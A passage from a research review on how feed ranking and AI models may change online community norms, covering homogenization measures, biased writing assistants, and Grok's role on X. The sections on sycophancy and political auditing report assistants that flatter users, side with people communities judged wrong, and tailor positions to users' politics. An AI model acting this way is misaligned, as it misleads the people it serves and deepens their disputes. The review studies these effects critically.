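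This limitation is a good reason to discount the null results on conduct, since people copy what others around them do, and those others had not changed. It is a much weaker reason to discount the null results on perceived norms. If feeds distort a person's sense of what is normal, changing that person's feed should be enough to change it. Brady's experiment was therefore a fair test of that claim, at least for established users and a modest change in their feeds, and it did not find the predicted effect.

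### Randomizing whole communities

To find out whether a feed can shift a norm, researchers would have to assign feeds to communities. They could recruit 150 forums with few members in common and randomly divide them into three groups of 50. In one group every member would get a new ranking, in another a random half of the members would get it, and in the last group nobody would.

The half-treated forums can show how the change spreads. Their untreated members have the same feed settings as people in the untreated forums, so if they behave differently from those people, they must be responding to the treated members around them. Comparing half-treated with fully treated forums would show whether there is a tipping point. If treating everyone changes conduct far more than twice as much as treating half, the norm probably depends on most of the community changing together.

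Researchers would measure each of the four outcomes in every forum. They would ask members what they approve of and what they think others approve of, to distinguish a real change in approval from a misperception. They would also ask how members feel about the opposing camp. They would code all replies, including those by people who never answer surveys, for harshness and for whether anyone objected. The experiment should run for at least six months, to give people time to join, leave, follow each other and rewrite the rules.

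The main drawback is statistical. Members of one forum resemble each other, so a hundred answers from the same place contain less information than a hundred answers from different places. If researchers survey m people in each forum, and a fraction r of the variation in answers lies between forums, then

effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Surveying 100 people in each of the 50 fully treated and 50 untreated forums would give 10,000 answers. If r is 0.05 (an invented but modest figure), they carry only as much information as 10,000 / 5.95, or about 1,680, independent answers. An experiment of that size would have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, but detecting one of 0.03, like the fall in affective polarization that Stray and colleagues found, would take about 2,000 forums. The design is therefore useful only if treating a whole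 community has a much larger effect than treating its members one at a time, which is what people who worry about tipping points believe.

It would also need the cooperation of whoever controls the ranking. A browser extension reaches only the volunteers who install it, and the ones in these experiments did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Bluesky may be the easiest place to start, because communities there can run their own feeds. The operators of a few hundred feeds could agree to each use one of two rankings, chosen at random, for half a year. Members could still switch to another feed, so the researchers would have to track who left and count them with the community they started in.

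## Do shared assistants make communities more alike?

A popular assistant can reach members of many forums at once. For those forums' norms to become more alike, not only members' wording but also their opinions would have to become more similar, and then what each group approves of and punishes. Models clearly make wording more uniform when they rewrite a text, but the evidence that whole communities now write more alike is much weaker. Experiments show that a biased assistant can shift its user's opinions, but none of the studies below measured whether a real community came to approve of different conduct.

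### Wording after a model rewrites it

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, studied more than 880,000 texts, in work that Nature Human Behaviour published in 2026. Their most direct test used 1,000 stories from the subreddit r/WritingPrompts and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT came out. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite each text, with neutral requests such as "Rephrase the following text". They then gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures:

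- how likely two randomly chosen words are to be the same
- how unpredictable the choice of words is
- how far apart grammatically linked words are
- the number of different words divided by the total number of words
- how many words occur only once

The variance of these scores measures how much the texts differ from one another. It falls if they all become equally plain or equally elaborate. Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting reduced it by 21% to 50%. The largest fall, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, came when Llama 3 rephrased the stories.

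In the main results, the variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, request and type of text. It also fell when Gemini rephrased the stories, but that fall could have been chance. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, a rise that was significant on only one of the two statistical checks.

The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning. Four of the researchers compared 20 stories with their rewritten versions and rated the similarity of their content 2.97 out of 3 on average. So this experiment shows people's styles becoming more alike, not their ideas.

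Style also carries information about the writer, and the rewrites removed some of it. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess people's traits from their writing. When the classifiers guessed the party of members of the US Congress, their accuracy score fell from 0.66 on the original speeches to 0.59 on versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. Random guessing would score 0.49. The classifiers also mistook Republicans for Democrats more often after the rewriting. Members of the photography forum might similarly find it harder to tell which side a reply came from. That could matter for norms, since people learn most readily from their own side.

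The evidence from real communities is weaker. Sourati and colleagues tracked how much the writing varied in 318,490 r/WritingPrompts stories, 80,238 abstracts and 379,583 local news articles from 2018 onward. Variance fell over time in all three after ChatGPT's release, but the abstracts had already been growing more alike. Only the news articles showed an immediate drop. The amount of AI-written text significantly predicted later changes in variance for the abstracts and stories, but not for the news articles. For the stories, the test used 20 months of past values from each series to explain 83 months of data, which makes it easy to find patterns that won't recur. Anything else that changed how people wrote after November 2022 could also have contributed to the declines.

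### How comment length can mimic convergence

In August 2026, Fengming Liu posted a paper reporting that conservatives on Reddit began writing more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives did not. Liu withdrew the finding in November, explaining in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) that the measure had mostly tracked the length of people's comments.

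Liu had used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to calculate the average similarity between comments each month. Each comment's embedding was an average over its words, which makes long comments look similar whatever they are about. Suppose each word's numbers consist of a part that all English text shares and a part of its own. In a longer comment, more of the individual parts cancel out in the average, while the shared part stays.

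If the individual parts vary at random, the similarity between two comments of n words is

n / (n + k),

where k is the squared size of a word's own part relative to the shared part. With k = 10, two 10-word comments have a similarity of 0.50 and two 100-word comments have one of 0.91.

Now suppose comments on the photography forum shrink from 100 words to 60 between 2020 and 2022 and then stay at that length, while their content remains just as varied. The table shows what a researcher would find using k = 10.

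| Year | Words per comment | Measured similarity | Trend from 2020–2022, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2021 | 80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2022 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2023 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 2024 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Suppose that shorter comments score as less similar, and that a community's comments get shorter until 2022 and then stop getting shorter. Measured similarity would fall until 2022 and then level off, even if members became neither more nor less varied. A researcher who expected the fall to continue might wrongly conclude that something, probably ChatGPT, made members more alike after 2022.

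This is close to what happened on r/AskConservatives, one of the two subreddits in Liu's data. Right-wing users' comments there shrank from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then levelled off. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. Similarity was 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150, a difference eight times the effect Liu had reported. They also replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, to scramble the content but keep the lengths. This reproduced 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and progressives.

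For the corrected analysis, Liu compared comments only with others of similar length and used an embedding model designed for comparing sentences. Across all six million comments, the shift among right-wing users of r/AskConservatives after ChatGPT's release was 0.13 standard deviations (95% interval −0.21 to 0.48), compared with 0.96 under the original measure. Liu also tried more than two thousand other dates as the supposed turning point, and ChatGPT's release did not stand out among them.

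The corrected data do not rule out every effect. The comparison between the two camps could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 3.5 standard deviations or more. The results also depend on the starting year. If the series begins in 2021 instead of 2019, both left-wing and right-wing users of r/AskConservatives became more alike after ChatGPT's release, though only the result for left-wing users remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Users of r/AskALiberal, the other subreddit, show no such change with either starting year. Members of both subreddits could use the same assistants, so a change in only one probably has a cause specific to that subreddit.

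Liu did find that left-wing and right-wing comments on r/AskConservatives had grown more alike earlier. Given one of each, a classifier could tell which was which 69% of the time in 2019 but only 57% of the time by 2022. The gap stopped shrinking before ChatGPT appeared. Liu did not test why it shrank, but the finding shows that members of an online community can come to write more alike without using a chatbot.

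### Which other studies the warning reaches

Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that use embeddings to measure how alike texts are. They judged that 10 had a medium or higher risk of the same problem, including half of the 12 that compared different periods. Those cover writing such as petitions, online reviews and university admissions essays. The ratings are Liu and Shu's own judgments based on the published methods, and they identify findings that need checking without showing that any are false.

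The problem can also arise when texts get longer. On two technical question-and-answer sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, similarity between answers rose by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. Similarity rose even more in the scrambled data, because people had started to write longer answers. Once Liu and Shu removed the effect of length, the apparent homogenization disappeared.

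Random assignment offers some protection. Liu and Shu reanalysed an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some people got an AI-generated idea before writing a short story. Their stories were more alike than those written without help under all three embedding models that Liu and Shu tried, including the one whose results had misled Liu. But one common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and then rescales the rest, reversed the result. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average to begin with, so rescaling magnified their small remaining differences. Correcting carelessly for length could therefore hide real homogenization.

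News can also make a community look homogenized when it isn't. Liu and Shu chose 30 American political events in advance and found that comments in different threads became more alike in the week of each event and the week after, then returned to normal by the sixth week. The increase disappeared when they removed that week's dominant topic, because it came from people talking about the same subject. A forum full of posts about a new camera might look homogenized for the same reason.

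Liu's warning also applies to the complexity scores that Sourati and colleagues used, even though those scores don't involve embeddings. The unpredictability of a text's words and its share of different words both depend on its length. In Liu's Reddit data, the spread of word unpredictability shrank after 2022, but it followed the spread of comment lengths almost exactly, and the shrinkage vanished when Liu adjusted for length. Sourati and colleagues describe no such adjustment for their complexity scores. Length is less likely to distort their rewriting experiment than their historical comparison, because the experiment starts from the same texts, but models may shorten long texts and lengthen short ones. That would make the texts more alike, but it would be less worrying than a shrinking range of styles. Comparing the variance among texts of similar length would show how much of the effect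 is due to length.

### Who is writing the replies?

A community could also become more uniform if models write more of its posts and comments. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tests for this by comparing communities where people ask practical questions, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with hobby communities such as r/photography, where members mostly share projects and pictures. If people were pasting in chatbot answers, machine-like comments should have become more common in the advice communities than in the hobby ones.

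Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI-text detectors on 223,775 comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25 and found no difference between advice and hobby communities in how much the AI-written share had changed. Using the better detector, they estimated the change in advice communities minus the change in hobby communities at −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to 2.2. For posts, they estimated that the AI-written share had risen 2 to 3 points more in advice communities.

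These numbers measure the difference between the two kinds of community, not the share of comments that AI wrote. If members of r/photography and r/legaladvice had started using chatbots to the same extent, the difference would be zero. The detectors also missed most comments by DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2, two of the four models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested, and they can't score very short comments. They also would not detect comments in which people put an assistant's advice on what to say into their own words.

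People also kept asking each other questions in public. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Newcomers therefore still had plenty of chances to see how regulars answered. Other researchers have found declines of 14% to 25% on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that its strict posting rules may encourage people to take borderline questions to a chatbot instead.

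### Carrying an assistant's words into conversation

People who pick up an assistant's language may keep using it without the assistant. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested this in two randomized experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*. In one, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. It gave some people warm, sympathetic suggested replies and others formal ones. Each person then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

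The researchers counted how many words in each utterance had also appeared in that person's chat with the assistant. To allow for words that anyone discussing complaints would use, they made the same count using the chat of someone who had used the other version. On average, 3.00 words per utterance matched the person's own chat, compared with 2.79 for the other person's. The difference is statistically significant but small, about one extra word in every five utterances. The paper also describes it as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, which is hard to reconcile with those averages.

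The interviewer was not a teammate, so this experiment shows that the wording carried over to another person but not that it spread through a group. In the other experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a video call solving a puzzle while a voice assistant interrupted with recorded messages. Riedl and colleagues varied whether its hints were helpful and whether its voice sounded human or robotic.

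After the assistant named one of the puzzle's main elements, teams used its term 6 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 15 points when the assistant was helpful and sounded human, and about zero when it was unhelpful and robotic. For minor elements, such as the gems in the chests, teams used the unhelpful assistant's terms about 11 points more often after hearing them, but the helpful assistant's terms 16 points less often. Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned (a coefficient of 0.35 in the same kind of analysis), even though most people did not consider the assistant a teammate.

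The effect on cohesion depended on the kind of assistant. Riedl and colleagues judged cohesion mainly by pronouns, on the theory that people in close groups say "we" more often. Teams with the helpful, human-sounding assistant used the word often, while those with the unhelpful, human-sounding one rarely did. Yet teams with the unhelpful robotic assistant showed the strongest signs of cohesion, perhaps because they united against it. A forum assistant that gives bad advice could also bring members together, at least if it is obviously an outsider.

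This evidence about cohesion is thin. Only five teams used each kind of assistant, so a single talkative team could have changed the pronoun counts. Every team had an assistant, so we can't tell from the experiment whether teams would have been closer without one. Riedl and colleagues also surveyed people about whether their team agreed on a strategy, and found differences between the four conditions. But their statistical test treated members of the same team as independent, and the test statistic they report does not match its p-value.

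### Biased suggestions and the writer's own opinion

An assistant can influence people's opinions as well as their vocabulary. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about social media with an assistant that favoured one side. Both their writing and the attitudes they later reported in a survey moved towards the assistant's position. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

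*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with two more experiments on 2,582 people in total. Of these, 1,485 wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group wrote alone. A second group could press a key to accept GPT-3.5's suggestions for continuing the text, which always favoured testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

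People who saw the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so the new information in them can't fully explain the shift. Even the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions showed a shift, but this finding is less certain because people who refuse every suggestion may differ from the average person who wrote alone.

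In the other experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with an assistant again moved towards its position, while those of people without one did not change. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. If the same were true on the photography forum, labelling an assistant as biased towards gentle criticism would not protect the blunt camp from its influence.

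It is unclear how the suggestions change people's minds. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), they may draw writers' attention to particular ideas while the writers are still working out what to say. Writers then add their own experiences and tone, which can make the AI's framing feel like their own. This could explain why people who accept no suggestions are still affected, but the paper describes its evidence as not strictly causal.

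An assistant can also influence opinions by answering questions. The experiment in *AI-Supported Information Seeking* varied the answers people received about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Biased information strongly affected their attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about the system were harder to sway. On a forum, newcomers who don't yet know the customs may likewise be more open to an assistant's advice than regulars are.

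These experiments show that biased assistants can move opinions in a chosen direction, but a community's opinions can all move without becoming more alike. In the invented forum from the first section, the blunt camp's average approval of harsh replies is 6 out of 10 and the gentle camp's is 4. If an assistant lowers everyone's approval by half a point, the averages become 5.5 and 3.5, and the gap is still 2. If it instead moves everyone a tenth of the way towards 3, the averages become 5.7 and 3.9, and the gap shrinks to 1.8. An average shift towards the AI's position could reflect either pattern, so researchers would also need to report whether the spread of opinions changed.

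The effect's size outside these experiments is also uncertain. Williams-Ceci and colleagues deliberately biased their assistants and measured opinions only over the short term. Ordinary assistants also lean in particular directions, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found, but usually less consistently than an assistant told to argue for one side. Any small shifts in opinion they cause could fade within days or grow as members read and respond to each other's posts.

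### Measuring what a community approves of

Someone can come to favour standardized testing without changing their view of how forum members should treat each other. Even someone who comes to disapprove of harsh replies may not affect a forum's norms if they never object to one. To find out whether assistants make communities' norms more alike, researchers would have to measure what members disapprove of and what they do about it.

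Suppose an assistant encourages people to open every critique with a compliment. The table shows how two forums might respond, with invented numbers.

| State of the two forums | Critiques that open with a compliment | Members who disapprove of leaving it out | Critiques without one that draw an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 20% and 60% | 10% and 50% | 5% and 25% |
| Only wording converges | 80% and 80% | 10% and 50% | 5% and 25% |
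| Approval and enforcement converge too | 80% and 80% | 50% and 50% | 25% and 25% |

A survey could distinguish the last two rows, which a study of wording could not. It would show members of both forums the same twenty critiques and ask which ones they disapproved of, what they thought other members would say, and whether they would object. Because both forums would see the same critiques, changes in the length or subject of members' posts would not affect the comparison. Researchers would still have to count real objections, because people may not act as they say they would.

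Moderators' past decisions could provide a longer record. Researchers could train a separate classifier for each subreddit and each year since 2019 to predict which comments moderators remove, using classifiers like those that identified Reddit's "macro norms". They could then run the same comments through all of them. If the predictions for different subreddits become more similar over the years, enforcement has probably become more alike. The training comments would need to be of similar length each year, or the problem that misled Liu could return. Researchers would also have to check whether the moderators had started using the same automatic filter, which could make removals more alike without changing what members approve of.

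Neither record would show that assistants caused the change. To test that, researchers could randomly give some forums a general assistant, others an assistant that knows the forum's own rules and past decisions, and the rest no assistant. They should focus on norms where general advice conflicts with local custom, such as the pretence on r/nosleep that every story is true.

After six months, the researchers would remove the assistants and keep counting objections. If members still object to critiques that lack a compliment, they have internalized the norm.

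## Does everyone get the same answer, and know it?

Researchers can give every member of a forum the same assistant for six months, but outside an experiment members choose their own, and even the same product may answer two people differently. If the photography forum's blunt and gentle camps get different answers about harsh replies, assistants could maintain or widen the divide between them. Even if everyone gets the same answer, members who get it privately may hesitate to act on it because they can't tell whether others got it too.

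### Which assistant each camp asks

Many people share an assistant. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Gemini, 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. Two adults picked at random would both use ChatGPT about one time in five.

The best evidence that political camps turn to different assistants comes from X, where anyone can tag Grok or Perplexity, an AI search service, and ask whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed all 1,671,841 such requests made in English from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity.

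When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false, and the remaining third were milder disagreements. If each party asked only its favourite bot, they would get opposite verdicts on about one in seven of these posts.

Human fact-checkers often disagree too. In a sample of 100 posts, they agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, with Grok 54.5% of the time and with Perplexity 57.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement between the bots may therefore come from claims that are hard to judge. Both bots were more likely to rate posts inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts, so neither bot sided with Republicans.

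Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. People from different parties can therefore draw different conclusions from the same answer once they know which company's model wrote it.

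A reputation for bias can make other assistants less persuasive too. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had read that it was biased against their party. Such reputations can change quickly. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

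### When one assistant gives different answers

Two members who use the same assistant may not get the same answer either. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six companies' systems. The scripts were identical except for the user's politics, which came out in small talk. The user then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, four of the systems behaved like this:

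| System | With liberal users | With conservative users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Agreed with them | Agreed with them |
| Grok | Gave centrist answers | Agreed with them |
| Claude | Almost never took a position | Took one with 35% of strong conservatives, without siding with them |
| Gemma | Took no position | Took no position |

Five of the six systems gave every user the same position on climate change and Nazism. Grok was the most accommodating to climate sceptics. All six agreed with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they can adapt to users but avoid doing so on some subjects.

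If the same pattern applies to manners, an assistant would give both camps on the photography forum the same advice about racist insults, which hardly anyone there defends. It would be most likely to give them different advice about harsh replies, where they need the same answer. The pattern can also change without notice. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

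Real conversations may contain fewer political hints than these scripts. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 people ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. On the two AI judges' seven-point scale, that would put the answers Democrats and Republicans get less than 0.2 points apart. The slant was in what the answers emphasized, since only 2 of 576 answers about voting recommended a candidate. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that memory alone makes little difference to most political answers.

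### Assistants that flatter

An assistant can also tell two people different things by agreeing with whoever is asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

One of their tests compared the models with members of the subreddit r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and members vote on who was in the wrong. In a sample of 2,000 posts where members had voted against the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The sample left out posters whom members had cleared, so it can't show how often models are too harsh. But someone who asks a model instead of posting there will often miss the criticism that members would have given.

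Cheng and colleagues also tested the effects of flattery in a live experiment, described in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a franker assistant. Those with the flattering one ended up 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The flattering assistant also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Even so, people trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

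Suppose a blunt member of the photography forum calls a beginner's picture terrible, the beginner complains, and both ask the same assistant about it. It could tell the blunt member that honesty helps people improve and the beginner that nobody deserves such treatment. Both would then return to the thread more certain they were right and less willing to give way. The experiments covered only one person in each quarrel, so they don't show how often this happens.

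Flattery can also harden political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments, with 3,285 people and four political topics, in which brief chats with flattering bots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chats with disagreeable bots did the opposite. The one-sided choice of facts drove these changes, while the praise mainly made the chats more enjoyable. People considered the flattering bots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

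Ordinary assistants flatter people too, but they did not drive people apart in the experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82.3% predicted that they would. In the experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of it to share. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary assistant, or after talking to one instructed to flatter more.

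The ordinary assistant flattered users, giving 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller when they used it than when they decided without help. The more flattering version narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it. Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and objections that come with it. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, which fits this explanation.

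Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with franker advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattering advice with no advice. Both can be right if flattering advice is worse than frank advice but better than no advice. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, only bots with special instructions changed political attitudes in the experiments on extremity, and standard models had no effect.

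But a forum member whose harsh reply has started an argument is more like the people in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment than like someone dividing up an investment. The member has already acted and wants to hear that the reply was justified. For quarrels about conduct, I would therefore give more weight to the evidence that flattery makes people less willing to back down.

### Two camps with one assistant or two

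The calculation below extends the opinion model from Tsirtsis and colleagues by giving each camp its own assistant. It shows when different answers would push the camps' opinions further apart.

Suppose approval of harsh replies averages 0.35 in the gentle camp and 0.65 in the blunt camp, on a scale from 0 to 1, and members read only their own camp's posts. As before, people give 30% weight to their original opinion (s = 0.3), and the assistant moves every post a tenth of the way towards its neutral point v (m = 0.9). A camp's average in the next round is then

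0.3 × (starting average) + 0.7 × (0.9 × present average + 0.1 × v).

The average stops changing when the next round equals the present one, which gives

final average = 0.81 × starting average + 0.19 × v.

| Assistants | Gentle camp | Blunt camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| One for both camps, neutral at 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| One for each camp, neutral at 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
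| One for each camp, neutral at 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The gap widens when the assistants differ more than the camps do. An assistant that only echoes its camp leaves the gap at 0.30, so flattery drives the camps apart only when it exaggerates people's views. The result is the same whether the two neutral points belong to rival products or to one product that adapts to its users.

Some members will also use the assistant the other camp prefers. If 70% of each camp use the assistant that leans their way and 30% use the other, the average neutral points are 0.38 and 0.62, and the gap shrinks slightly to 0.29. With these assistants, the gap would widen only if more than three-quarters of each camp chose the one that leans their way.

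The result changes if the camps mix fully, so that everyone gives equal weight to every member. The gap then falls to 0.09 without any assistant, and a single assistant again moves only the forum's average.

With two assistants, the gap depends on whether members use them to write or to read. If the assistants edit what members write, everyone still reads the same mix of posts, and the gap stays at 0.09. If they explain posts to readers, each camp gets its own version of the same thread, and the gap rises to 0.13. Fact-checking bots are tools for reading, so they could divide people who follow the same discussion.

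### How far apart the assistants are

Some tests make rival assistants look very far apart. 林 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *AI也有政黨傾向？* that a research team called Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 American elections and told them not to hedge. When the models picked a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time.

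But a model forced to choose could pick the same party every time even if its preference is slight. The models also declined to answer in more than a fifth of cases, and the companies' ordinary chat apps refused the question. Ratings of normal answers show a smaller contrast. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people judged answers to 200 political prompts from Reddit users. Every model's default answers won more approval from liberals than from conservatives, except Grok's, which leaned different ways on different issues.

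Differences between assistants could grow if companies train each one on its own users' reactions. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible spiral in which Democrats and Republicans choose different models, each model learns from its own users, and the growing difference attracts more users from the same party. The paper cites an experiment in which Republicans more often chose Grok and Democrats more often chose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

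To test the second step, they trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the copies chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Some of that difference is chance, because two copies trained on identical feedback would also differ a little. But in all 15 pairs, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats.

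The audiences were deliberately extreme, and gentler training of two of the models produced different answers to only 3% to 4% of questions. Companies can also prevent the split by pooling feedback. In a smaller test with one model, replacing each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population cut the share of different answers from 32% to 4%. Nobody has yet observed the full spiral among real users, and an assistant as widely used as ChatGPT already gets feedback from both parties.

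### Asking Grok in front of everyone

When someone tags Grok in a thread on X, both sides of an argument can read the reply, which should make it harder for Grok to tell each side what it wants to hear. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,735 such exchanges from August to November 2025 and reported little flattery. Grok often kept the same answer when users objected.

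People often used Grok to settle arguments. In about 22% of the exchanges, users wanted to check a fact, and in 19% they wanted support for their own side. Mei and colleagues list "truth arbiter", "advocate" and "adversary" among Grok's roles. Some people asked it to reprimand a user for hate speech, and it usually did. That comes close to enforcing a norm, though the model has no standing in the group and can't exclude anyone.

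Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, also found people using Grok as an arbiter in 182,707 conversations, many of them about elections, wars and vaccines. But within the same conversation, Grok's posts got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than posts by people. The gap in replies matters more for norms, because replies let readers see that others have read an answer and what they think of it.

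Most answers have very few readers. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 requests and replies from the first three months after Grok joined X's threads. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. In Mei and colleagues' later data, half of the replies got 20 views or fewer within two days. The posts that started those conversations had a median of 39,304 views, roughly 2,000 times as many.

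Where and when people made their requests explains part of the difference. About 80% of the requests in Bobek and colleagues' data were replies inside existing threads, and the median request came five hours after the thread began. Grok answered within three minutes, but by then many readers had probably left the thread.

Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, which suggests most people had not made a habit of consulting it. This figure probably overstates how many people stopped after one try, because the researchers had only a sample of Grok's replies, and someone who asked ten times could appear in it once.

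### When a public answer becomes common knowledge

Chwe's account of ceremonies explains why a large audience creates common knowledge only when people can see that others are watching too. Someone who finds a Grok reply deep in a thread, with no likes or replies, has little reason to think anyone else has read it. Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok may work more as "a private resource" than as a public intervention. Anyone can in principle read these answers, but on a platform the size of X they rarely create common knowledge.

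People in a small group can get the same answer and know that they have. If two people are arguing and one of them tags Grok, both will probably read the answer, and each will know that the other has. The same could happen among fifteen regulars in a thread on the photography forum, and they may be most of the people who ever object to a harsh reply. If moderators pinned the answer and members commented on it, the rest of the forum could see it too. A few of Grok's answers on X also get a lot of attention. Its posts averaged 39 likes in Migliarini and colleagues' data, while Bobek and colleagues found a median of zero.

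Community Notes create common knowledge more reliably than Grok's answers do. People who see a misleading post can expect others to see the note under it. X also uses bridging to choose the notes, so readers learn that people from different camps accept the note, which they can't learn from a Grok answer.

But notes are scarce and slow. Among 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about, only 4.9% received a proposed note, and contributors rated fewer than a fifth of the proposed notes helpful. The median helpful note took 21 hours to appear.

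Grok might also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator, a news site, describes a paper by Zhou and Hou that compared activity after Grok's launch with a projection of the earlier trend. New notes, ratings, contributors and requests for notes all fell below the projection. But something else could have caused the decline, and Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok requests were no less likely to receive a helpful note. If Grok did cause it, X would be replacing a few widely seen notes with many answers that almost nobody sees.

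Making an answer public also has a drawback, because everyone can see where it came from. Partisans in Renault and colleagues' experiment responded differently to Grok's fact-checks only when they knew Grok had written them, and on X they always know. Some users in Mei and colleagues' data dismissed Grok as a mouthpiece for Elon Musk, and others dismissed it as controlled by the mainstream media. Everyone in a thread may know what Grok answered, and know that the others know, without either side expecting the other to accept it.

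A public assistant might still help people object to bad behaviour. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that relied on Grok. Within a day, 36 of the self-written corrections had drawn a personal attack on the user, but none of the Grok ones had. But the people who turned to Grok may have been more cautious or chosen calmer threads, and the study did not count insults aimed at Grok.

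If Grok does protect people, more members might object to harsh replies. But by Henrich's reasoning about costly displays, an objection that carries no risk is weaker evidence that the objector cares. Others may learn that the reply broke a rule, but not that anyone would defend the rule.

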